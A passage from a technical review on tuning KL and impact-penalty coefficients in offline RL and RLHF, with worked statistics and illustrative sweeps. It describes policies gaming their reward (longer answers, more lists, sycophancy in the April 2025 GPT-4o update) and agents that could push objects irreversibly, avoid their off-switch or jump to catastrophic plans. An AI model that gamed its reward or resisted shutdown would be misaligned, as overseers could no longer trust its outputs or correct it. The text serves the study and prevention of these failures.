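Their own method multiplies each critic's temporal-difference error by the difference between its prediction and a rival's, then averages the products over held-out transitions. Because the error is not squared, random outcomes cancel out. In the example, the correct critic scores 0 and the wrong one 3.125, before the method subtracts a correction for imperfect rivals. The method selects the critic with the smallest worst-case score. van der Laan and colleagues prove that this critic is close to the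 best candidate, under certain conditions on the environment and the data. They can relax these conditions by also estimating how often the new policy would visit each state. In their tests, the method often did better than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and about equally well on a broader benchmark.

These methods make FQE's settings less arbitrary, but they still choose among a set of candidate critics. If every candidate overestimates the value of the same action missing from the logged data, the chosen one will too.

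### When the log is informative enough

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that choosing the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating the return of each. Suppose someone had a reliable method for selecting the better of two policies. To estimate a policy's return, which lies between 0 and 1, they could compare it with an imaginary policy that always earns 0.5. If the real policy wins, they raise the imaginary policy's return to 0.75, and otherwise they lower it to 0.25. Seven such comparisons, each halving the remaining range, locate the return to within 1/128, so selection can't need much less data than evaluation.

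The number of logged episodes needed for evaluation can grow like A^(H−1), where A is the number of possible actions at each of H steps. For two actions and 21 steps, that is about a million episodes before allowing for the desired accuracy. The number can be this large because a reward may depend on an exact sequence of actions, which a log of other behaviour hardly ever contains.

FQE can work with a reasonable amount of data if the log covers the states and actions that all the candidate policies would reach and FQE's critic is flexible enough. Methods that select the critic with the smallest Bellman error also require the log to cover an optimal policy and one of the candidate critics to be nearly correct for that policy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a critic that is 100 times too large everywhere. It ranks every action correctly, so the policy that follows it is optimal, but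 its Bellman error is huge.

A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the log, so the coverage condition tends to be hardest to meet at the lowest coefficients in a sweep. Liu and colleagues tested such a sweep on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They trained policies with conservative Q-learning, which penalises high value estimates for actions outside the log, and varied the penalty coefficient and the number of training steps. They split a million logged transitions evenly between training and selection. Neither FQE nor their own method, which estimates Bellman errors by a regression with cross-validated settings, consistently beat picking a policy at random.

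This result contradicts Paine and colleagues less than it seems to. Liu and colleagues judged each method by its single top choice instead of its top five, compared runs of one algorithm, and did not arrange for the log to cover every candidate. Their setup is also closer to an ordinary penalty sweep, so their result is better evidence of what to expect from one.

On simpler control problems with better data coverage, combining fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) with Bellman error was more successful. The ten policies that FQE ranked highest were shortlisted, and the one with the smallest Bellman error was selected. FQE sometimes badly overestimated the policy it ranked first, but its top ten usually included good policies.

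### Allowing a few real trials

Many published results in offline reinforcement learning depend on real trials that the papers hardly mention. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that researchers often train policies at many settings, test every policy in the target environment and report the best. They distinguish this practice from deploying a single policy untested, choosing among policies after deployment, and continuing to train one policy on new experience. They propose stating the number of test episodes as a budget.

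The evaluation budget can change which algorithm looks best. In results that *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reanalysed, two algorithms swapped places in the ranking once the budget reached eight evaluations.

To measure this, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies for each algorithm and dataset and repeatedly drew eight at random. A bandit algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating promising ones, chose which of the eight to run next. Each trial was a single episode, so its result was noisy. After every trial, they recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best so far.

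None of the ten existing algorithms did consistently well on all nine datasets. Three of them, which learn a simulator, had originally been tested only on robot locomotion. On the other tasks, they never ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning. Settings that work well on one family of tasks are evidently a poor guide to what will work on another.

More trials sometimes led to a worse choice because some policies had a mediocre average return but occasionally did better than the good policies ever did. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose one policy always earns 80, while each of three distractors earns 100 half the time and 20 otherwise. After one episode of each, the chance that a distractor looks best is 88%, compared with 50% if there is only one distractor. The problem fades as repeated trials make the average returns clearer.

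Real trials sample the true objective, so enough of them will find the best policy, but this can take many episodes. With eight policies and returns between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding bound from earlier requires about 1,150 episodes per policy to guarantee, with 95% probability, a choice within 0.1 of the best. In practice, estimates from the log can reduce that number, even when they are too biased to be used alone to choose a policy.

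Konyushkova, Chen and Paine (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, start from estimates based on logged data and update them with each trial. For a single policy, suppose the estimate from the log is a return of 80 with a standard error of 20, and four trial episodes average 50 with the same standard error. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is 65. Their method also uses similarity between policies, so a bad result for one policy lowers the estimates for others that behave similarly. That should suit a penalty sweep, where neighbouring runs often behave similarly. On several benchmarks, including some with real robots, combining logged data with trials did better than using either alone.

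Newer work also counts the trials used for further training. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which policy to improve, and for how long, given a set of policies trained offline at different settings and a fixed number of new interactions. The best policy before fine-tuning may not be the best afterwards. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a short straight-line forecast to each policy's recent results and uses bounds on these forecasts to choose which policy gets the next trials. This method used the budget better than committing to one policy at the start or dividing the trials equally. A straight-line forecast can't show that a policy will improve for a while and then collapse, so the trials have to continue for as long as the training does.

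## Checking language models with measures kept out of training

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a real trial is to ask people which of its answers they prefer. Ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also score their runs with a second reward model, benchmarks, or a detector of reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward). They can use any of these measures to choose the penalty coefficient in a KL sweep. How well a measure works depends on which errors it shares with the proxy reward and whether training has already used it.

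### Human ratings

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a direct test of a reward model. The researchers saved an Anthropic assistant at several points during training and asked crowdworkers to talk to pairs of these snapshots, choosing the better of the two replies at each turn. They discarded choices that workers were unsure about. The assistant improved, but by clearly less than the reward model's scores predicted.

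A good part of that gap came from the prompts. During training, the policy wrote a single reply at the end of a conversation produced by other models, whereas the crowdworkers talked to it from the start. When Bai and colleagues used the same reward model to score the crowdworkers' own conversations, its predictions came much closer to the ratings. The prompts in a sweep should therefore resemble the conversations users will have with the finished model.

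A win rate p from n ratings has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 64% and 400 ratings, that is 2.4 percentage points. Comparing two runs takes more ratings because both win rates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% significance test, each run needs

n = 7.84·(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

ratings, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)² and the two numbers come from the normal distribution.

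| True win rates | Ratings needed per run |
|---|---|
| 54% and 64% | 375 |
| 59% and 64% | 1,500 |
| 63% and 64% | 36,000 |

Raters can also compare two runs directly instead of comparing each with the reference policy. If the logistic formula behind reward models holds, the run with a 64% win rate beats the one with 63% about 51.1% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 17,000 direct comparisons, compared with 72,000 ratings when the two win rates are measured separately. But the formula may not hold. Bai and colleagues point out that if A leads B by 2 points of reward and B leads C by 2, A's lead over C is probably less than the 4 points that the formula implies.

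Raters also disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. If each rater independently had a 25% chance of giving the wrong verdict, two raters would agree 62.5% of the time. A true win rate of 64% would then be measured as 57%, and every measured difference in win rate between runs would be half the true difference, so detecting it would take about four times as many ratings.

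Four hundred ratings give a less precise estimate when they cover the same few prompts than when each covers a different prompt. With ten ratings for each of 40 prompts, and a correlation of 0.3 between ratings of the same prompt, the standard error is 4.6 points, compared with 2.4 for 400 different prompts.

More ratings do not help when people like something the developer doesn't want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users about nearly anything, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert writes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* that its training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update scored well on benchmarks, and users who tried both versions preferred the new one. Expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.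 The user trial came after training, but it probably measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up reward, whether people liked an answer at the time.

### A second reward model

For a check that required fewer resources, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's score rose above the second's. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimization, and larger second models were also better at distinguishing good policies from bad ones.

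The two models' scores can't be compared directly, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its predictions. Bai and colleagues gave the scores a common zero by subtracting each model's average score on a shared set of answers. A sweep can skip this step if it uses the second model only to rank the runs.

A peak in the second score is useful for choosing β, but a gap between the two scores does not show where to stop. If the first score rises by 0.6 and the second by 0.3, the first overstates the improvement, but the rise in the second is still a reason to continue.

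To see what splitting the data can correct, write the two rewards as

r₁ = u + c + e₁ and r₂ = u + c + e₂,

where u is the true value of an answer, c is an error common to both models, and e₁ and e₂ are errors peculiar to each. Training on r₁ raises u, c and e₁. The second model doesn't count the rise in e₁, but it counts the rise in c as an improvement. If the labellers overrated confident answers, both halves of the data contain that bias. Bai and colleagues accordingly say that their experiments are not conclusive, because the two models may fail in the same places.

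Bai and colleagues give an example of an error that reward models trained on separate halves of the same data could easily share. They compare two answers to a request to explain US presidential elections. The first is an admission of ignorance, and the second is a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. They considered the first answer better, but their reward models scored the second much higher.

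Splitting the data seems to reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly. Halving the number of comparisons lowers it by at most about one percentage point, according to the formula Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data. But accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how a reward model scores the unusual ones that training produces.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed this with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and trained five reward models from each. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

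Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors than those from different runs, and gave higher scores to each other's top-scoring answers. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore suspect that the split-data test understates reward hacking, since both of its models started from base models with the same pretraining data. A second reward model for a sweep should be trained on different comparisons and, if possible, start from a different base model.

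Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two judges of their trained policies: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. PaLM 2 judged each pair of answers eight times in each order, and the majority verdict counted. Its verdicts showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the KL divergence grew. A sweep scored by the larger reward model could therefore have favoured too weak a penalty. Because PaLM 2 was expensive to run, they used it only for policies trained with the largest reward models.

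Answers also become harder for any learned judge to compare as the policies improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on answers from their early models, but only 67% of the time on answers from their latest policies. About once a week, they collected new comparisons of the latest policies' answers and retrained on them. A developer could keep a second reward model up to date in the same way, as long as they didn't also train the first one on those comparisons.

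### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five models give a bad answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give an ordinary answer 1.5:

| Way of combining the scores | Bad answer | Ordinary answer |
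|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0 | 1.5 |

If the mean is used, one faulty model can determine the result. The other two rules avoid this, though the last requires choosing another coefficient.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a gold reward model in place of people, after deliberately mislabelling 25% of the training comparisons. A single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which considerably lowered the final gold score. With either of the cautious rules, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation without notably lowering the score. Improving the reward therefore allowed a penalty 20 times weaker. They chose each method's coefficient by its final gold score, which a practitioner would not have.

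The lowest-score rule also requires the models to share a zero point for each prompt. If one model scores all answers to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, the rule will use only that model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred near zero.

They found that ensembles helped less than Coste and colleagues had reported. When they used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, single models won against the original policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with one pretraining seed won 87.3% of the time, and one with five pretraining seeds 90%. In reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further, even the more varied ensemble did not prevent some obvious failures:

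- In a chat task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, whether raters had preferred them or not. After training, the share was about 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. So did the longest sequence of characters found in the same order, with or without gaps, in both the summary and the post, which is a measure of copying.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers.

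The ensemble could not correct these errors because its members made the same ones. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

For each run in a sweep, a practitioner can measure how well several reward models agree on the ranking of its answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement fell during training, especially under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. Low agreement is a reason to distrust a run's reward. The models also agreed about the lists, so high agreement is weaker evidence that the reward can be trusted. Simple measures of lists, length, numbers and overlap with the source text take almost no compute and would have revealed all the changes listed above.

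An ensemble takes less compute when its members share weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the members share one base model and differ only in a final layer or a small set of added weights. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, those members probably share more errors than separately pretrained ones. If training maximises the ensemble's combined score, the ensemble is no longer an independent check. A team with five reward models could train on four and keep the fifth for selecting the coefficient.

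### Development and unseen benchmarks

Benchmarks check skills such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. They are easy to repeat, so developers consult them often and gradually adapt their choices to the particular questions. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training assistants, addresses this with two suites. The team made its decisions with a development suite and did not look at scores on a second, unseen suite while it worked. Comparing scores on the two suites at the end shows how far the team's choices of data, algorithms and hyperparameters, such as a penalty coefficient, fitted the development suite in particular. Both suites cover the same skills, except that the unseen one has no safety test.

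A model can score well on benchmarks without giving answers that people like, and vice versa. Lambert quotes the developers of the Qwen models, who found in 2023 that preference training raised human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. The developers of Olmo 3, another open model, released a checkpoint with better scores in mathematics, code and reasoning instead of the ones that did best on chat tests judged by a language model. Such tests are easy to overfit. Lambert gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model that appeared to beat GPT-4 on one of them, AlpacaEval, but could not match frontier models in real use. Long answers had raised scores on these tests so much that AlpacaEval's developers added a correction for length.

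A sweep also needs separate scores for different kinds of prompt. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, their policies overreacted to anything remotely sensitive and, for example, recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A sweep over β could not have found this remedy, because changing the KL penalty would have moved the optimisation of both objectives in the same direction.

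### Detectors of reward hacking

A detector looks for signs that a policy is exploiting its reward. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build one from a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, usually 128 or 256, before scoring it. InfoRM's training objective favours information that predicts people's preferences and penalises other information about the answer. The detector then compares the trained policy with the reference policy:

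1. Compress a sample of the reference policy's answers, and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the results.
2. Compress each of the trained policy's answers into a vector s, and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ). A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the reference policy's answers vary little.
3. Flag the answer if a distance this large would occur less than 1% of the time among the reference policy's answers, assuming that these are normally distributed.
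4. Report the share of flagged answers.

The share should be about 1% for an unchanged policy. In Miao and colleagues' experiments with ordinary reward models, the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

They used the detector to set two coefficients, β and γ. β is the weight on compression in the reward model and is unrelated to the KL penalty. γ is the weight of a penalty on the distance D, which they propose in place of the KL penalty. The share of flagged answers rose late in training when either coefficient was below 0.1, but stayed low at 0.1. They chose 0.1 for both rather than a higher value because more compression might remove useful information and a stronger penalty would restrict the policy more than necessary. GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting models also favoured 0.1.

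The evidence for the choice of γ differs in quality from the evidence for the compression weight. γ penalises the same distance that the detector measures, so raising it would lower the share of flagged answers even if the answers got no better. Only GPT-4's verdict is a separate check on γ. The compression weight does not penalise D directly, but changing it may change the detector, which relies on the compressed answers. The training details list no candidates above 0.1 for either coefficient, although the discussion of the results also refers to larger values.

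Early stopping is a better test of the detector because the policy did not train against D. Miao and colleagues trained a policy on an ordinary reward model and used the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop. GPT-4 judged the result better than that of training with a KL penalty, for which they had considered eight coefficients between 0.0001 and 1.

The detector measures how unusual an answer is, so a policy that learned an unusual but better way of answering might also trigger it. To check that outliers were cases of reward hacking, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. That check would miss a fluent false answer or a flattering one. The method also depends on InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacking.

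### Why selecting on a check differs from training on it

Suppose 10% of the runs a team might train are good, and a test correctly classifies 90% of good runs and 90% of bad ones. Out of 100 runs, 9 of the 10 good ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 bad ones. A run that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good. Since 18% of runs pass, the team needs to train about 5.6 runs on average to get one that passes.

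If the team adds the test to the training objective, and a small change to the weights is enough to make a bad model pass, training will probably find that change. Nearly every run will then pass, and the chance that a passing run is good will be no higher than the original 10%. Selection, by contrast, keeps or discards whole runs without altering them, so the test's error rates don't change.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

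odds of good after a pass = odds before × (chance that a good run passes / chance that a bad run passes).

In the example this is 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. Selection achieves much less when fewer runs are good and the test is weaker. If 1% of runs are good, and good runs are only twice as likely to pass, a run that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Passing two tests with independent errors, each 90% reliable, would raise the chance that a run is good from 10% to 90%. Tests with independent errors are hard to find, as ensembles show.

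Most sweeps keep the run with the highest score instead of the first one that passes, which favours runs that the check happens to score too highly. With only six runs, this effect is limited. A long automated search that uses each score to decide what to try next is more like training on the check.

A more serious problem is that the runs of one sweep are not independent, because they share a reward model, a set of prompts and a reference policy. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all six runs are good and a 90% chance that none is. If none is good and the test makes independent errors, at least one run still passes 47% of the time. Finding a run that passes therefore raises the chance that it is good from 10% to only 19%. The number of failures also matters, because if five of the six runs fail, the single pass is probably a test error.

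Some checks may also do more good in training than when kept out of it. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of good runs from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless for telling good runs from bad. Accepting any run then gives a 60% chance of a good one, compared with 50% from selection, and takes one run instead of 5.6 on average. This could happen if the test pushes the policy towards real quality early on, before the policy learns to exploit the test. A team that can do only three runs has another reason to train on the test, since without such training the chance that any of the three would pass is 45%.

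Once the test has been used in training, it can no longer show whether the share of good runs has risen to 60% or stayed at 10%. That requires a second check that training has not used. It is therefore reasonable to put some proxies into the reward, as Coste and colleagues did with their ensemble, and to keep at least one good measure out of it.

### A complete sweep

The following invented example combines a second reward model with human ratings:

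1. Divide the human comparisons in half. Train the proxy reward model on one half, and a second reward model with a different base model on the other.
2. Set aside three groups of prompts, for training, selection and final confirmation.
3. Train one run at each of six coefficients, all for the same number of steps. Measure the KL divergence and the proxy reward.
4. Score the runs with the second reward model on the selection prompts.
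5. Ask people to compare each run's answers with the reference policy's on 400 of those prompts, with one rating per prompt.
6. Choose a coefficient by a rule fixed in advance, and collect fresh ratings for that run alone.

The lowest coefficient here, 0.001, is the one Bai and colleagues chose after their own scans. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary because it subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward at the KL divergences they usually saw, which were below 100 nats. Both reward columns show the gain over the reference policy.

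| β | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Second reward model | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.03 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 27 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.003 | 85 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 58% |
| 0.001 | 260 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 47% |

The KL divergence and the proxy reward both rise as β falls, as they should if every run trained properly. Between β = 0.03 and β = 0.01, the proxy reward rises by about 0.017 for each extra nat of KL divergence, which lies between the two coefficients, as the earlier inequalities require. These checks don't show which run is best. Selecting by the proxy reward would give β = 0.001, but people chose that run's answers over the reference policy's only 47% of the time.

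The second reward model scores the run at 0.01 highest, as the human raters did. It scores the runs at 0.03 and 0.003 equally, but the human win rate was five points higher for 0.03. That difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The second reward model might also share an error with the first, such as scoring long answers too highly, which would inflate its score for the run at 0.003.

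Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.4 or 2.5 points. The drop from 64% to 47% is far too large to be noise, but the lead of 64% over 63% could easily be noise. If the team had no other information about the two runs, there would be a 38% chance that 0.03 was the better coefficient. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 36,000 ratings for each run, which is 2,400 hours of work in total at two minutes per rating.

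The one-standard-error rule avoids that expense by choosing the strongest penalty within 2.4 points of the best score. The cutoff is 61.6%, so 63% qualifies and 59% does not, and the rule picks β = 0.03. Preferring the stronger penalty makes sense here because, in the table, moving one step weaker than 0.01 lowers the score by six points, while moving one step stronger lowers it by only one. The chosen run is also only 9 nats from the reference policy instead of 27, which leaves less room for errors that neither the raters nor the second reward model noticed.

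The team then collects 400 fresh ratings of this run on the confirmation prompts, because a score used to select a run tends to be too high. Suppose the run wins 248 comparisons, or 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 67%. It is then very likely better than the reference policy. The result does not show that 0.03 is better than 0.01, and the team need not claim that. If the run won only 55%, the difference from its earlier score would be harder to attribute to chance, and the team should look for differences between the two sets of prompts or raters. Switching to 0.01 and reporting its earlier 64% would bring back the bias that the fresh ratings were meant to remove.

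The procedure takes 2,800 ratings, or about 93 hours at two minutes each. The team could use them more efficiently by dropping the two runs that the second reward model scores lowest and spreading the same 2,400 selection ratings over the other four, which gives 600 each and a standard error of 2.0 points. But the second reward model might be wrong about one of the dropped runs. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing sweep, for example, the smallest coefficient was the best.

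These standard errors leave out the variation between random seeds. That matters little to a team that will release the policy it tested, but a team that wants to reuse the coefficient should repeat the training with new seeds for at least the leading values.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge both the choice of coefficient and the final score:

- Every coefficient tried, including runs that failed, with the number of seeds, the length of training and the scale of the reward.
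- The KL divergence, proxy reward and selection score of each run, so that readers can see whether the best value lies at the end of the grid.
- The origin of each check, including any data, base model or labellers it shares with the proxy reward, and whether training used it at any stage.
- The number of ratings, prompts and raters, the treatment of ties, and the standard errors.
- The rule for choosing the coefficient, and whether the team fixed it before seeing the scores.
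- The chosen run's score on fresh ratings, separate from the score that selected it.
- Results for each main type of prompt, with simple statistics such as average length and the share of answers that contain lists.

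## Loosening the penalty step by step when a bad run cannot be undone

A sweep depends on being able to throw bad runs away. In the last section's example, the team knew that the best coefficient lay near 0.01 only because it had also trained runs at 0.003 and 0.001, whose answers people liked less. Those runs did no harm, since only the raters saw them. But sometimes the only way to try a coefficient is to let a system act in the world, where it may break something that nobody can repair. Finding a peak means going past it, so a practitioner in that position has to settle for less than the best:

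1. Decide what result would be good enough.
2. Start with a penalty so strong that the system does nothing.
3. Weaken the penalty slightly, let the system act, and look at the result.
4. Stop at the first result that is good enough, even if a weaker penalty might do better.

The procedure is safe only if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour as the penalty weakens, and the gap between them is wide enough to include at least one trial.

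### Charging an agent for its impact

The procedure comes from work on impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. A KL penalty is a poor substitute for an impact penalty because an agent can do great harm even when the KL divergence is small.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the problem that a powerful AI could meet a harmless-sounding goal in a disastrous way. Shutting down the internet, for example, would filter all the spam from an account. They propose that the AI maximise

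u − λ·I,

where u is its success at the task and I is its impact. (They write μ for the coefficient.) They put an upper limit on u, so that no enormous success can pay for an enormous impact, and none on I.

This purely theoretical proposal measures impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. One version measures how much the AI changes the probability of any combination of values for millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

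Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced and tested, instead penalises changes in what the agent could achieve. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes less able to make many kinds of product, including whichever one its designers really wanted. The designers therefore pick some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns a critic Q_i for each. In state s, the penalty for action a is

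Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / ΣQ_i(s, nothing),

where "nothing" is the option of not acting. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off at no charge, since staying on makes it better able to reach almost any goal.

### How researchers have set the coefficient

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used small grid worlds in which an agent had 20 steps to complete a task worth 1 point. In one, taking the direct route to the goal meant pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. With 30 random auxiliary goals and a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.67, the agent reached the goal and left the crate movable. At small values of λ, it began pushing the crate into the corner again.

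Above λ = 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing else, so every auxiliary value fell to zero and the penalty was exactly 1. The goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default λ and negative when λ is above 1. In another grid, a simplified version of the method left the agent's off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. No single coefficient made that version behave well in every grid.

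The researchers ran an ordinary sweep and could see the true objective because they recorded side effects that the agent's reward ignored. For real use, Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective.

In a follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) raised λ during training, from 0.001 to 0.1, instead of lowering it. They used SafeLife, a much larger game in which an agent can destroy living patterns by accident. They started low because an agent that is penalized heavily before it has learned the task may settle on doing nothing. Starting low is sensible in a simulation, where early mistakes do no harm, but they warn that the agent can still make damaging mistakes while it trains. With a final value of 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving.

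With settings tuned on one task, the penalised agent caused 28% as many side effects on that task as an unpenalised one. When the same settings were reused on three other tasks, the figures were 39%, 63% and about 75%. The tasks differed in several ways, so the reused λ may not be the reason for the weaker results.

The 0.67 and 0.1 are not comparable because the SafeLife penalty is not divided by ΣQ_i. The right coefficient depends on the scales of both the penalty and the reward. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) gives an example in which an agent needed a larger coefficient to behave similarly after the cost of an unsafe state was reduced.

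Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that attainable utility preservation has no principled way to choose λ. They adjust λ during use, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it a little after each harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm does not exceed a chosen level. This works for frequent, minor harms but not for a harm so bad that one occurrence is too many, because the rule raises λ only after harm has occurred.

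### The order in which plans become optimal

TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, works out what happens as the penalty weakens. (TurnTrout is Alexander Turner, the first author of both papers on attainable utility preservation.) The analysis replaces λ with the allowance R = 1/λ, so the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

u − I/R.

Near R = 0 it picks a plan with the least possible impact, usually doing nothing. At a very large R it maximises u as though there were no penalty. In between, a plan with more utility and more impact overtakes another when R reaches

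(difference in impact) / (difference in utility).

TurnTrout's example is a choice of jobs, where utility is money and impact is time. Mowing a lawn brings in 20 dollars for one hour, and a newspaper round brings in 45 dollars for four. Mowing becomes worthwhile at R = 1/20, or 0.05 hours per dollar. The round becomes better than doing nothing at 4/45, or about 0.09, but mowing still scores higher at that point. The round takes three more hours than mowing and earns 25 more dollars, so it overtakes mowing at 3/25, or 0.12.

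Each plan is optimal over at most one interval of R. As R grows, the optimal plan's utility and impact never fall, for the same reason that a smaller coefficient never lowers the training score, as proved earlier. A practitioner who raises R from near zero therefore gets the optimal plans in order of increasing impact.

### Why a small step can cause a large jump

Meeting plans in order does not mean meeting all of them. Take three invented plans:

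| Plan | Utility | Impact | Net score at λ = 0.2 | At λ = 0.13 | At λ = 0.12 | At λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.4 | 4 | −0.4 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.2 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 8 | −0.6 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

The agent does nothing until λ falls to 0.125, and then it chooses the catastrophe. Smaller steps would not help, because the useful plan is not the best option at any λ. The useful plan yields 0.1 units of utility per unit of impact and the catastrophe yields 0.125, so any penalty low enough to make the useful plan worthwhile makes the catastrophe even more worthwhile.

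Armstrong and Levinstein worried that lowering the coefficient step by step could skip the safe range. They imagine someone lowering it a million times while the AI does nothing, then taking one more step that leads to dangerous behaviour.

A hard limit avoids the jump in this example. The agent takes the plan with the highest utility among those whose impact is at most R, so it would choose the useful plan at every limit from 4 up to, but not including, 8. TurnTrout proves that a hard limit reaches every plan that a weighted penalty reaches, in the same order. A weighted penalty can miss plans that a hard limit reaches, such as the useful plan here.

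### The buffer criterion

TurnTrout also gives a condition under which loosening a weighted penalty cannot take an agent straight from doing nothing to causing a catastrophe. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no impact. Impact is scaled so that reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, ignoring any plan that has less utility than another and at least as much impact. Suppose also that every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10, and that the best reasonable plan has 0.3 more utility than the worst one.

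While R is below 10, a catastrophe scores at most 1 − 10/R, which is negative, so the agent prefers to do nothing. At R = 1/0.3, or about 3.3, the penalty lowers the best reasonable plan's score by at most 0.3. That score is still at least the utility of the worst reasonable plan before any penalty, so the agent won't choose a plan less useful than the worst reasonable one. Catastrophes therefore require an R at least three times as large as a satisfactory result does.

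In general, write I_cat for the smallest impact of a catastrophe, I_ok for the largest impact of a reasonable plan, and u_best and u_worst for the utilities of the best and worst reasonable plans. The criterion is

(I_cat/I_ok)·(u_best − u_worst) ≥ 1 + α,

where α is the buffer. Here 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α = 2.

A refined version uses the fact that a catastrophe has to beat a reasonable plan, which is harder than beating inaction. Suppose the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4. A catastrophe can offer at most 0.6 more, for at least 9 more units of impact, so it cannot take over before R = 9/0.6 = 15. That is 4.5 times 3.3. The post describes this as a buffer of 4.5, but by its own definition 4.5 is 1 + α, and the buffer is 3.5. (Even this is conservative. The best reasonable plan has a utility of 0.7, and a catastrophe cannot beat that one until R = 9/0.3 = 30.)

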